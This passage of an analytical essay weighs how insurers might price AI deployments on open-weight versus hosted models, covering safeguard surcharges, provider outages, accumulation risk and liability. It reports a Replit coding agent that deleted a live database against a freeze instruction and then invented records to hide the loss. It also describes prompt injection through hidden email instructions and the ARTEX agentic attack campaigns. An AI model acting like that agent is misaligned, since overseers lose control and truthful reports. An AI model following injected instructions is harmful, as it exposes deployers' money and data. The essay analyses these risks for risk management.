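For small policies, an insurer could reasonably use the model's name to set the price, because asking for it takes one line on a form, while checking a filter requires a test. The insurer might apply a default surcharge to open-weight systems and remove it when the deployer proves that it has adequate protections. This seems the most defensible approach because the surcharge is for unverified safeguards. To be fair, the insurer would also need to ask similar questions of deployers using closed models, whose providers may have relaxed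 some safeguards or monitoring.

Policy wording could undermine even this version. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, partly because one failure could affect many policyholders. If an insurer counted a successful jailbreak as such a failure, B would pay extra for claims that its policy excluded.

### Indemnities and licences

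A hosted model can also come with an indemnity, the provider's promise to cover certain outsiders' claims against the customer. Gardner and Rubin, in *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies*, say that customers often seek indemnities against claims that an AI system or its output infringes intellectual property. These can be valuable because American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Customers may also ask for protection against privacy claims.

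The value of a provider's indemnity depends on the contract. If the provider caps its payments at $100,000 and the retailer settles a lawsuit for $400,000, the retailer or its insurer must pay the remaining $300,000. The provider may also attach conditions. As announced in 2023, Microsoft's copyright commitment to customers of its AI products covered only those who had used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters. Under a condition like that, a customer who turned off a filter would lose both the filter's protection and the indemnity. Before giving the retailer credit for an indemnity, an insurer therefore needs to read its scope, cap and conditions, and check that the retailer is meeting those conditions.

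Retailer B usually gets no comparable promise with a free download. Developers often release open weights under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which provide the material without warranty and disclaim the developer's liability. Gardner and Rubin warn that businesses using outside vendors or open-source models may inherit liability for improperly sourced training data unless they have clear contractual assurances and rights to audit. B could still use an open-weight model and buy such assurances from a company that hosts or supports it.

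This difference could justify a somewhat higher premium for B, but mostly to cover copyright claims, which an ordinary user can trigger without misusing the model. A copyright indemnity would not reimburse A for refunds that a fraudster tricked its agent into issuing, so an insurer should price the indemnity separately from safeguards against misuse.

### How large the surcharge would be

The size of a surcharge for missing safeguards depends on two numbers. Let m be the share of a guarded system's expected loss that comes from misuse, and let k be the number by which missing safeguards multiply that part. If the guarded system's expected loss is 1, misuse accounts for m and everything else for 1 − m. Removing the safeguards turns m into mk and leaves the rest alone, so, if premiums are proportional to expected losses,

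Premium ratio = 1 − m + mk

The values below are illustrative.

| Misuse share of guarded losses (m) | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.18 | 2.98 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 | 10.90 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 2.80 | 20.80 |

The surcharge for insuring a model without safeguards depends on the share of losses that misuse causes when safeguards are in place (m) and the factor by which misuse losses grow without them (k). As a fraction of the premium for a guarded model, the surcharge is m × (k − 1), so m matters as much as k. If k is 10, the buyer insuring the unguarded model should pay 18% more when m is 2%, and 2.8 times as much when m is 20%. With m at 2%, k would have to be 91 to reach the same ratio of 2.8. Showing that safeguards make misuse ten times harder doesn't establish m, and it establishes k only with further evidence that harder misuse means proportionately fewer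 or smaller claims.

Fixed expenses make the premium increase slightly smaller. With the textbook's $300 expected loss and $500 premium, a ratio of 1.18 raises the premium to about $583 instead of $590.

An insurer can easily get m wrong by using the misuse share for a bare system, which is higher by construction, instead of the share for a guarded one. In the 2% case with k at 10, misuse makes up about 17% of the bare system's losses. Using 17% as m would give a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 1.18.

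A single k also averages over kinds of misuse that safeguards affect differently. Anthropic's strictest classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud without malware. Suppose such classifiers affect only a quarter of the misuse losses on a retailer's policy, and removing them multiplies that quarter by 10. The average k is then 3.25, and with m at 20% the ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.45.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how large m must be to justify the cyber discounts. If the premium for a guarded system is 25% lower than for a bare one, the bare system's premium is about 1.33 times as high. With k at 10, this corresponds to an m of just under 4%. So a discount of the size that cyber insurers already give could be reasonable even if misuse causes only a small share of claims, provided that safeguards reduce those claims tenfold. If safeguards only halve them, m would have to be about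 33%, which seems high for a customer-service agent.

### Paying for the presence of a safeguard

An insurer that gives a discount for having a filter may reward filters that don't work, because deployers would have a reason to install the cheapest product that satisfies the insurer's questionnaire. Critics of regulation by insurance, whose work Trout discusses, have found insurers encouraging such box-checking in other fields.

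Trout and colleagues reply that prices should depend on test results. They would count how many attacks in a standard test succeed against an AI agent, instead of asking whether it has any protection against jailbreaks. They compare this to measuring a car's stopping distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. They also want larger discounts for stronger designs. Some defences against hidden instructions, such as CaMeL, separate the agent's commands from the outside data it reads, which guarantees certain security properties. Others try to recognise suspicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them.

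The reply is good as long as the tests resemble the attacks that lead to claims. A filter that blocks every request for ransomware might do nothing to stop a customer who lies about a missing parcel. The tests also have to be recent, because attackers find new methods, and cheap enough for the size of the policy. The paper acknowledges that thorough underwriting currently takes too much manual work for many customers and expresses hope that automation will reduce the cost.

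Testing also lets the insurer price Retailer B's running agent, including any filters B has added, its instructions and the limits on what it can do. If attacks rarely succeed, the insurer has no further reason to charge B for missing safeguards just because its model has open weights. Retailer A could score worse if it has connected its hosted model carelessly. Insurers would then apply the surcharge mainly to policies too small to justify the cost of a test, where they know little beyond the model's name.

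## The case for pricing the deployed system whatever model it runs on

An insurer can agree that safeguards deserve a discount without needing to ask about open weights. A rating factor is useful if it helps the insurer predict losses that it couldn't predict from its other questions. Once Retailers A and B have told the insurer what their agents may do, who checks the work and how the agents perform under attack, knowing which model each retailer uses may improve the prediction very little.

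Many applicants also couldn't give a simple answer. *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a survey in which 79% of developers adding AI to their products used open models and 71% used closed ones, so at least half used both. A retailer might send routine questions to a cheap open-weight model and difficult ones to a closed model, then change the split a week after buying its insurance policy.

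### One model, different systems

Trout and colleagues write that two systems built on the same model can have radically different failure profiles, depending on their guardrails, instructions, data sources and use. This is their judgement, and they do not measure it. A coding test offers some indirect evidence. Ramakrishnan reports that in May 2026 another company's software, running Anthropic's own model, beat Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, by 21.8 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Eight weeks later, only about three points separated the leading systems. The test measured ability rather than losses, but it shows that the software around a model can change the results considerably.

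Permissions probably matter more for insurance. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after its user told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss. Nobody had jailbroken it. An agent without permission to delete live data could not have deleted the database, whatever model it used.

The same authors mention a simple guideline called the rule of two. An agent should have at most two of these three powers:

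- reading material from untrusted sources
- seeing private data
- communicating with outsiders or making important changes.

Both retailers' agents break the rule because they can read strangers' messages, look up orders and issue refunds. An attacker who hides instructions in an email needs all three abilities to steal data or money. Requiring a person to approve each refund would therefore remove much of the danger at either retailer.

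Suppose a law firm uses an open-weight model to summarise its own documents, and its lawyers check the summaries against the originals. Suppose also that a manufacturer uses an agent built on a closed model to read and pay suppliers' invoices without human approval. Each system does 100,000 tasks a year, and an insured loss costs $5,000 on average. If one summary in 100,000 leads to a loss, the law firm's expected loss is $5,000 a year. If one payment in 10,000 leads to a loss, the manufacturer's is $50,000.

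These invented figures illustrate what an insurer would gain from asking different questions. If the lack of added safeguards raised the law firm's expected loss by a fifth, the increase would be $1,000. If the manufacturer had a person approve payments to new bank accounts and this stopped 80% of the bad payments, its expected loss would fall by $40,000.

The amount of use can also affect exposure far more than the choice of model. Trout and colleagues built rough indices of AI incidents and AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents about doubled and usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy and that the indices mix very different kinds of incident. Still, if a retailer's agent goes from a trial to handling every customer, its exposure could grow many times over during a single policy period.

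A fair objection to the contrast between the law firm and the manufacturer is that it changes everything at once. Car insurers don't ignore a driver's age just because mileage matters too. Even though Retailers A and B have the same permissions, customers and refund limit, the insurer still needs to know whether B's model makes a difference.

Running an open-weight model might justify a further surcharge if businesses that do so tend to have weaker controls in ways that the insurer's questions miss. The developer survey gives some reason to suspect this. Only 51% of teams using open models got their systems into production, compared with 63% of teams using closed ones, and the gap was wider at large companies. Ramakrishnan's explanation is that closed providers supply infrastructure, security controls and support, while the tools for running open models remain incomplete. But a team that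 never launches its product cannot harm a customer with it, so the survey is weak evidence about losses. An insurer that has tested B's agent would need better evidence to justify the surcharge.

### What people claim for

The strictest safeguards on hosted models are designed to stop people getting help with weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the AI disputes that have become public involve quite different problems. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. The table lists some of the cases and incidents they describe, along with the protections most likely to have helped.

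| Case or incident | What went wrong | Protections that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A chatbot invented a refund policy | Checking answers against the real policy |
| Wolf River Electric's suit against Google | An AI search feature allegedly made false claims that cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts | Checking facts and correcting errors quickly |
| Wrongful-death suits | In one case, a chatbot allegedly told a user to kill himself | Safeguards for users in distress |
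| Salesforce's Agentforce | Researchers found a flaw that could expose customer records | Secure design and tighter access to data |
| Replit | An agent deleted a live database | Narrower permissions and backups |

A classifier that looks for weapons or malware would probably have done nothing in any of these cases. It would not help with a discrimination claim either, because a hiring tool can reject older applicants unfairly without anyone asking it a dangerous question.

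Copyright is a mixed case. Disputes over the books and images used to train a model mostly concern its developer, and a deployer's filter can't change the training data. But a filter can stop the model from reproducing a protected text, so hosted models do come with some safeguards that matter for ordinary claims. Safeguards for users in distress may be another example.

Lawsuits are also a skewed sample of insured losses. If a fraudster tricks a retailer's AI agent into paying refunds, the retailer may absorb the loss or claim on its own policy without going to court. Many lawsuits settle privately, and some take years. The largest AI cases tend to name developers such as Google and OpenAI, whose risks differ from a retailer's. Misuse is probably rarer in public litigation than in a retailer's claims, though nobody knows by how much.

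Because of this mismatch, an insurer can't adjust the whole premium based on how well a classifier blocks weapons requests, though B's missing safeguards may still cost something. The classifier's targets and the likely claims would overlap much more for a security company whose agent attacks clients' networks to test them.

### The 19-day suspension of Fable 5

Hosted models also bring losses that a downloaded model avoids. Fable 5's customers had no warning of the export order that followed the Amazon report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer that day.

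Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began. For customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

For a business that depended on the model, this was an interruption caused by a supplier. Insurers cover some such losses under contingent business interruption insurance, which pays for lost income or extra costs when a supplier's failure disrupts the policyholder. But Anthropic had withdrawn a working product to obey the law, so a policy worded to cover only technical failures might pay nothing. Insurers also often exclude large outages at model providers.

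Suppose Retailer A had moved its agent to Fable 5 on release day. At 100,000 conversations a year, about 5,200 would have taken place during the suspension. Having staff handle them at an extra $5 each would have cost about $26,000. But Anthropic's other models stayed available. If A had switched to Claude Opus 4.8 within two days, the extra staff cost would have been about $2,700, plus the cost of switching.

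Even the smaller sum is large compared with the invented $60 a year that missing safeguards added to B's expected loss in the earlier pricing example. If A's policy covered the whole $26,000, one such suspension about every 430 years would add $60 a year to A's expected loss. With a covered loss of $2,700, it would take one about every 45 years. A deductible or waiting period would reduce the insurer's share, but a rare outage could easily offset a small difference in expected losses from misuse.

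The real event was probably mild for most shops. Few businesses could have rebuilt an important system around Fable 5 in three days, and a customer-service agent rarely needs the most capable model. The order would have done much more damage if it had covered a model companies had used for a year, or all of Anthropic's models at once.

Specialists had less choice. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, filled the gap. An insurer would therefore want to know what a policyholder uses its model for and how well the next-best model would do the same job.

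Businesses can lose a model through its provider's decision as well as a government order. Haridas (2026), in *Model Independence Is the AI Strategy Insurers Can't Afford to Ignore*, complains that leading providers are retiring older models faster than ever, often with little notice. Businesses then have to rework their connections to other software, test the new model's answers and rebuild processes that may have taken months to set up. A provider can also change a model's behaviour without withdrawing it, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

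### What portability is worth

Ramakrishnan is chief executive of Armilla, a managing general agent, meaning it designs and sells policies on insurers' behalf. He uses the suspension to argue for open weights, which he says give a business a credible right to exit. A business that holds its own copy of a model has another option if the developer shuts the model off, raises the price or changes the rules of use.

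He discloses that Armilla gains from wider use of AI, including through demand for liability cover, and says he has no commercial interest in whether models are open or closed. He may have one, though, since businesses that run their own models may take on more responsibility and want more insurance. In any case, his essay is about who will hold power in the AI market, and he doesn't propose a lower premium for open weights.

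Ramakrishnan acknowledges that software that works well with one model may depend on that model's behaviour, such as how it uses tools or when it refuses. He would measure how easily a company can switch models by how many weeks its engineers would need to move live traffic to another one. He also notes that a self-hosted system can still depend on a cloud company, scarce chips, outside security updates or the terms of a licence.

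Self-hosting also exposes B to failures that A pays someone else to handle. If B's only server breaks on a Saturday, its agent may stay down until Monday. Trout and colleagues say that model providers are still less reliable than the big cloud companies, but a small retailer may well be less reliable than either.

A can also prepare to switch models by keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup or arranging access to a second closed provider. B may find it hard to switch if it has trained its model heavily and never tried another. Portability is a benefit, but an insurer should give credit for a tested backup, and either retailer might have one.

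### When one failure reaches many policyholders

An outage at a model provider worries an insurer mainly because of accumulation risk, the risk that many policies produce claims at once. Two groups of policies with the same expected loss can be very different to insure if one carries more of this risk.

If an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, it can expect 20 losses a year on average, totaling $2 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be fairly close to that, and it would exceed $3.5 million in fewer than one year in 1,000.

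Now suppose all 1,000 policyholders depend on one system that has a 2% chance of failing in a year. If it fails, each policyholder loses $100,000. The expected total is still $2 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 98% of years and $100 million in the other 2%.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per policy | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected total claims | $2 million | $2 million |
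| Claims in a very bad year | About $3.5 million | $100 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | About $1.5 million | $98 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | $150 per policy | $9,800 per policy |

The last two rows assume that the insurer wants enough money to survive all but one year in 1,000, and that investors want a 10% return on the capital they supply. On those assumptions, the shared failure raises the price before expenses from $2,150 to $11,800. Few customers would pay that, so an insurer would more likely exclude the shared failure, lower its limits or pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

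Real groups of policies fall between these extremes, and the structure of the AI market pushes them towards the dangerous end. Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for models that businesses reach through an API. Their figure comes from *2025*, a report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The report estimates Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, or 88% together. These estimates are based on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers, weighted by the size of each business and checked against companies' published finances. They approximate shares of spending, not the share of AI systems that used each provider.

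The market has since become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the next edition of the report, puts Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. (Menlo invests in Anthropic.) The rise in the largest share matters more to an insurer than the combined 95%, because the three companies would not normally fail together. If the 1,000 policyholders were divided in the same proportions, a fault that reached all of Anthropic's customers would cost $55 million.

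Spending also understates how much businesses use open models. Menlo Ventures gives them 4% of spending but 19% of usage. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports a much higher share of usage on a service that the cloud company Vercel runs to route requests between models. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens there (the units of text that models process) but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. An insurer needs to know which of its own policyholders depend on which provider and how much each could claim, which neither measure shows directly.

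Backups would reduce the damage. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a live backup with a different provider. That seems hard to reconcile with Haridas's account of businesses scrambling to replace retired models, unless many of the backups are untested or serve only the simplest tasks. A backup protects much better against an outage than against bad answers. Software can switch immediately when a model stops responding, but thousands of businesses may keep using a model for weeks after it starts giving customers subtly wrong advice.

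Several other sources of accumulation affect both A and B. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, and B may rent its machines from one of them. Both retailers may use the same payment service or the same standard for connecting agents to tools. A court ruling that makes businesses liable for more of what their agents do would apply to both.

### Flaws that spread with the weights

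Open-weight systems are not independent of one another. B runs its copy on its own machines, but the weights are the same as everyone else's. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many products, a flaw in one model can cause failures across all of those products.

Open models are about as concentrated as closed ones were in 2025. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on Menlo's latest survey, reports that Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 61% of US businesses' spending on open models, DeepSeek 15% and GLM 11%. If an insurer covered only businesses running open models, and its customers matched those shares, one serious flaw across the Kimi models could affect 61% of them. In practice, those customers would be running different versions, some of which might not have the flaw.

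Fixing the flaw would also take longer, because each deployer has to install the fix. If the provider of a hosted model takes two days to fix a flaw for 1,000 customers, those customers are exposed for a combined 2,000 days. If 1,000 businesses run their own copies, and half install the fix after 10 days and the rest after 100, the total is 55,000 days, which gives an attacker more than 27 times as much opportunity.

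Central control also has a drawback, because a bad update to a hosted model can reach every customer before anyone notices. B can keep its old version while it tests the new one, and businesses that update on different days are less likely to fail at the same time. But this benefit depends on B testing and installing updates, since known flaws will remain if it leaves the old version running.

An AI insurer could push policyholders to update sooner by scanning their systems and warning them about new weaknesses, as many cyber insurers already do, or by making timely updates a condition of cover. It has much less influence over whether a large model provider goes offline.

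### Which retailer adds more to the insurer's worst year

Accumulation depends on the insurer's other customers, so no single loading is correct for open weights. Suppose an insurer already has 550 customers who rely on A's provider, each of whom could claim $100,000 after an outage. Adding A raises the cost of that outage from $55 million to $55.1 million, while adding B leaves it unchanged. If the policies cover provider outages, B should pay a smaller accumulation loading than A, and the saving could easily exceed a modest surcharge for misuse.

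The answer changes if the policies exclude outages and other failures at model providers. The losses from A's dependence on its provider then fall mostly on A, not the insurer. If the insurer still covers losses from flaws in a model that the policyholder runs itself, and B is slow to install fixes, B could reasonably pay more. B could also reasonably pay more if the insurer specialises in businesses running open models and already has hundreds of customers using B's model.

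For a typical insurer today, whose customers mostly use a few hosted models, the comparison favours B if the policy covers outages and B keeps its model up to date. The insurer then has no good reason to add an open-weights surcharge to the price it reached by testing B's agent.

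## The case that misuse losses fall on victims and their insurers

Retailer B's insurer can test B's agent, but it has no hold over a criminal who downloads the same model. Suppose the criminal strips out the safeguards and uses the model to break into a dental clinic's computers and steal patients' records. The argument against charging B for this has four steps:

1. The clinic, or its cyber insurer if it has one, pays for the investigation, the repairs and any claims from patients.
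2. B had no part in the attack, so the clinic cannot recover the money from B or B's insurer.
3. A surcharge on B's policy would go to an insurer that has none of the clinic's bills to pay.
4. The criminal does not pay the surcharge, and would have had the same weights if B had never used them.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Here the externality comes from the release of the weights, and B's use of them does not add to it. Charging B for it would be like raising a locksmith's liability premium because burglars buy the same tools.

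Competition would probably remove such a surcharge anyway, since a rival that left it out would have no extra claims to pay.

### Losses that still reach the deployer

The argument does not cover misuse that passes through B's own system, as when an outsider tricks the agent, or a customer or employee uses it to harm someone else. These losses could be a tiny share of all misuse and still matter to B's premium. Suppose a model contributes to $100 million of misuse losses a year, and criminals with separate copies cause 99% of them. If the remaining $1 million falls on 10,000 deployers, that averages $100 each, a third of the $300 expected loss in the earlier pricing examples. The externality argument therefore shows that B's premium should not be based on total misuse losses, but it doesn't show that B's share of them is negligible.

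A break-in at the deployer can also turn its AI system into a tool for attacking others. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026), a blog post by a security engineer, mentions a China-linked attacker that ran open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into, using the victims' computing power. A server that B has set up to run a large model might attract such attackers. A has a similar problem if someone steals its API key and sells access to others. In both cases the insurer should care more about the retailer's ordinary security than about the model's refusals.

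### What attackers used in 2026

The externality argument depends on criminals using open-weight models, and by late 2026 there was good evidence that they did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access from illegal API resellers. The resellers give criminals a way to use hosted models too.

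The framework that attracted the most attention was ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX directs several AI agents through an attack, from finding targets to copying out data, using whichever language model the user connects.

Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches that investigators linked to ARTEX. Vehent reports that the attackers mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model from China, and to a lesser extent GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. They used an old method, finding online services that returned a customer's record to anyone who supplied a valid identifier and then trying identifiers in bulk. One of the services let customers check the progress of a loan application.

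According to an FBI alert reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some of the harm therefore fell on individuals, who may have had no insurance against it. The alert also describes an attack through ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use for cloud backups, that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. For cyber insurers this is accumulation risk, and it would be the same whichever AI model those customers used in their own products.

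CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes a later, larger campaign to a group the company calls VAPOR PANDA, which used DeepSeek and another commercial language model. According to Trent's summary of the findings in *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), the group has links to China and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. A person still directed the work, but agents ran many of the intrusions in parallel.

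On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's required term for AI.) According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the bureau announced no arrests and identified no culprits. Victims may therefore have nobody to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter attackers.

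Criminals and governments also misuse closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include hacking, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. One, linked to Iran, used Claude to help target US naval forces, according to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026). Vehent notes that OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports the group's finding that both state-backed groups and criminals increasingly use generative AI in their operations.

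Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the operations in Anthropic's report used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is only weak evidence that Fable's strict safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only a little over two months of the period, and Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new.

### Why nobody can compare the totals

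An insurer would benefit from knowing what share of AI-assisted crime uses open-weight models. The published cases can't provide this, because investigators are much more likely to see some kinds of misuse than others.

A host can publish the misuse it finds in its records, but a criminal who runs a model on a private machine leaves no such records. The victim may notice the intrusion but usually sees only the resulting traffic. Vehent points out that in the Korean cases each request looked like normal use of the service, and that the attack became visible only when someone combined many weak signals.

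| Evidence | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's records | Anthropic's misuse reports | Models that attackers run themselves |
| Files from attackers' machines | The ARTEX settings and session histories that CrowdStrike recovered | Attackers who protect their machines better |
| Victims' network records | The traffic patterns in the FBI's warning | Which model the attacker used |

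Suppose criminals carry out 400 AI-assisted attacks in a year, 100 with hosted models and 300 with their own copies of open-weight models. If investigators identify the model in 30% of the hosted cases and 5% of the open-weight cases, they will publish 30 hosted cases and 15 open-weight ones. Hosted models would then account for two-thirds of the known cases but only a quarter of the attacks. The rates are invented, and no one knows the real ones.

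Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompts that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The prompts confirm that attackers abuse hosted models, and this evidence doesn't depend on the providers' own accounts. But the analysis is about cloud-based AI, so it can't show how often other attackers ran models locally.

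The bias could also run the other way for some tools. The NCSC describes current attack frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, and some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex". An attacker who uses ARTEX with an open-weight model may be easier to find than one who asks a hosted model for help with one step of an attack.

A model's name also doesn't show where it ran. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells hosted access to them, as do many other companies. Vehent argues that there is no account to suspend when attackers use open weights, which is true if they run the model themselves. But one of the post's examples is PROMPTSTEAL, malware from the Russian state hacking group APT28, which sent its requests to an open-weight Qwen model through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The host could have cut off that access, as the provider of a closed model could.

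The distinction matters for the externality argument because, if most criminals rent open-weight models from hosts, better monitoring by hosts would reduce misuse and somebody would have records of it. Neither is possible if most criminals run their own copies. Casper and colleagues warn that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track, which makes it difficult to find effective places to intervene.

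An insurer can be more confident about how the attacks succeeded. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness among those the attackers exploited, and it thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the exploitation. The victim's own insurer therefore has the most influence over these losses. It can ask the clinic about its passwords and backups, and charge less if they are good, without knowing anything about the attacker's model.

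### Who could be liable

The argument's second step, that the clinic can't recover its losses from B, depends on the law. Besides the criminal, the clinic might sue whoever developed, hosted, modified or deployed the model.

The developer often has the most money, and it decided to release the weights. Its obvious defence is that the criminal removed the safeguards and chose the victim. A host that served the model to the criminal has a weaker defence, because it could have checked the criminal's account and closed it. Someone who removed a model's safeguards and published the result made the attack easier, but may be anonymous or have no money. B is the least plausible defendant, because neither its copy nor its system played any part in the attack.

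Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable. A criminal might use a model that a Chinese developer released, an anonymous person modified, and a site in a third country hosted.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and counts software, including AI, as a product. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into its own commercial product, an injured person can hold the business liable for a defect in the software, but not the people who gave the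 software away.

Publishing a model's weights is not enough to qualify for that exemption. A model with a restrictive licence may not count as free and open-source software under the directive. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting might be acting commercially, and courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial.

This creates a possible reason to charge B more that has nothing to do with criminals. If A's agent injures someone because the closed model inside it is defective, the injured person may be able to sue both A and the model's developer. If B's agent uses a model that qualifies for the exemption, B may have to pay alone. A's advantage is smaller if its contract lets it recover little from the developer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic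 and International Studies, argues that caps on vendors' liability shift risk to the businesses that deploy AI, and from them to consumers.

For a retailer the difference is probably small, because the directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Neither financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough on its own. A customer-service agent that issues refunds will rarely cause the harms the directive covers, though an app that gives medical advice could.

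The same limits would keep most of the autumn's victims from using the directive against a model's developer. The clinic is a business, so it cannot claim for its own repairs. An individual whose medical device failed in an attack would have a better case, particularly since a third party's role in the damage does not by itself reduce a manufacturer's liability. But the claimant would still have to show that the model was defective, and the developer could reply that the criminal had changed it into a different product.

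American law varies by state. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both A and B, so neither could use that defence if its model invented a refund policy. Other defences remain available, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer could still argue that a criminal caused the clinic's loss. B would hardly need that argument, because it did not develop, modify or use the criminal's copy.

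### Making developers insure

If the externality comes from releasing weights, a more direct remedy is to make developers liable for some of the resulting harm. But liability has little effect on a firm that can't pay damages. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Trout lists this problem among the distortions that insurance might correct.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that cost $20 million and halved the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. It would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer would not buy it.

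Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $10 billion of insurance. Ignoring expenses and profit, the premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so the developer would gain by buying the safeguard. This incentive exists only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard halves the risk. If the insurer charges $100 million either way, the law ensures that victims are paid but gives the developer no new reason to buy the safeguard.

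Insurers do not currently offer anything close to $10 billion of cover. CSIS says that OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at about $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A law that simply required $10 billion of ordinary insurance might stop developers from operating.

Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers only a few major developers and only catastrophic risks. It would prohibit pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because these would leave the risk with the company. Ideally the developers would form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have a reason to insist that they follow good practice. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual for the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons or the collapse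 of critical infrastructure, alongside catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

Open-weight models are hard to cover under this arrangement because copies stay in use even if the developer stops paying premiums or goes bankrupt. The mutual would have to collect enough at release to cover many years of possible misuse, and that amount would be very hard to estimate. ARTEX is a smaller example of this problem. Its developer took down the original code in October, but the FBI's alert reports that modified and archived copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

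A mutual would also let rivals set one another's costs. If most members sold access to closed models, they might set a high price for open releases because they feared competition. A developer in another country might never join. A government could require membership of any company that wanted to do business in its territory, but that would not stop criminals from downloading the weights.

A government backstop avoids some of these problems because it can pay for losses wherever the model came from. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare one, modelled partly on the Price–Anderson Act for nuclear power, for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders at once. Under that act, private insurance pays first, and the operators of all the country's reactors contribute if the damage exceeds that coverage. CSIS would introduce the AI version in stages, starting with a shared database of AI incidents,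 because insurers need the data to set prices.

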